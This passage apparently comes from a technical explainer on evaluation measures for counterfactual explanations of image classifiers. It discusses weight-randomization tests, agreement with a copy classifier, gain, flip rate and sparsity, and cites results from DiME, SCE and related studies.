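Another test needs no planted feature. Researchers replace some or all of the classifier's trained weights with random numbers and generate the explanations again. If an explanation stays the same, it can't depend on the trained values of those weights. The test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good, because a wrong explanation may also change.

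The papers on the CFE model don't report this test, but we can work out part of the result for the smallest MI edit. With two classes, the choice of filter depends only on the linear head. If we replaced all the convolutional layers' weights and kept the head, the smallest edit would raise the same filter as before, even though that filter would no longer detect what it had learned to detect, such as a red eye. The choice of filter therefore fails the test for the convolutional layers.

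Replacing the head's weights instead would nearly always change the choice. MC filters should change after either replacement because they depend on both the activations and the weights. A trained explainer would need retraining after each replacement, since one trained on the old activations might change its output merely because the new inputs differ from its training data.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues use a copy for a different purpose, to measure the non-adversarial rate. The copy has learned the same task, so a meaningful edit should affect both networks. This check can't compare edits to g directly, because filter 15 in one network has no particular relation to filter 15 in another. It would first need an image, such as the blackbird photographs with the painted eye and wing or FCVE's pictures.

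A faithful counterfactual can fail on the copy if it exposes a quirk of the original classifier that the copy didn't learn, because only the original's label will change. The measure therefore favours explanations of behaviour that similar networks share, although someone repairing one particular classifier may need to find its quirks.

### What the newer measures can miss

Bender, Kunz and colleagues warn that most of these measures are necessary but not sufficient. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would change the labels of both the original and the copy without changing anything meaningful in the picture. They see signs of this in SCE's results on hair colour. SCE's edits worked on both the classifier and a copy far more often than DiDAE's, but they often looked like masks or strange textures, and DiDAE's images led to a higher gain, 35.5% compared with 23.4%.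 (The figure for SCE comes from a single run.)

For this reason, they give gain the most weight. They argue that meaningless edits can't improve it, because the classifier learns nothing from them. They measure it on real images in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the class. But gain can be high even when an explainer fails on most images. In their tests on the squares, DiME had a gain of 69.1%, although its edits worked on both the classifier and the copy for only 8.0% of the images. In the 2025 study, DiME's gain on the squares was 9.3%, while FastDiME's went from −3.3% to 66.3%. The two studies used different procedures, so gain seems to depend strongly on how the repair is done.

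Not all new methods are tested this way. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) emphasise speed and image quality in *FiRe*, and report that their image editor is about three times as fast as the strongest recent alternative. They measure realism and how well a face keeps its identity, though one of their five tasks concerns removing a shortcut, the pacemakers visible in some chest X-rays.

The measures would also need adapting for filter edits. One can compute the flip rate directly from the edited g, but a high rate would mean little because the MI explainer is trained to change the label. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues define sparsity as one minus the average change divided by the largest change, leaving the largest out of the average. Any edit to a single filter would therefore score a perfect 1, whether or not the filter detects one thing. Diversity compares two counterfactuals for the same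 image, but the MI explainer offers only one for each target class. Gain would require images for the classifier to train on. FCVE could generate them, but the decoder might add a useful feature that the filter edit had missed.
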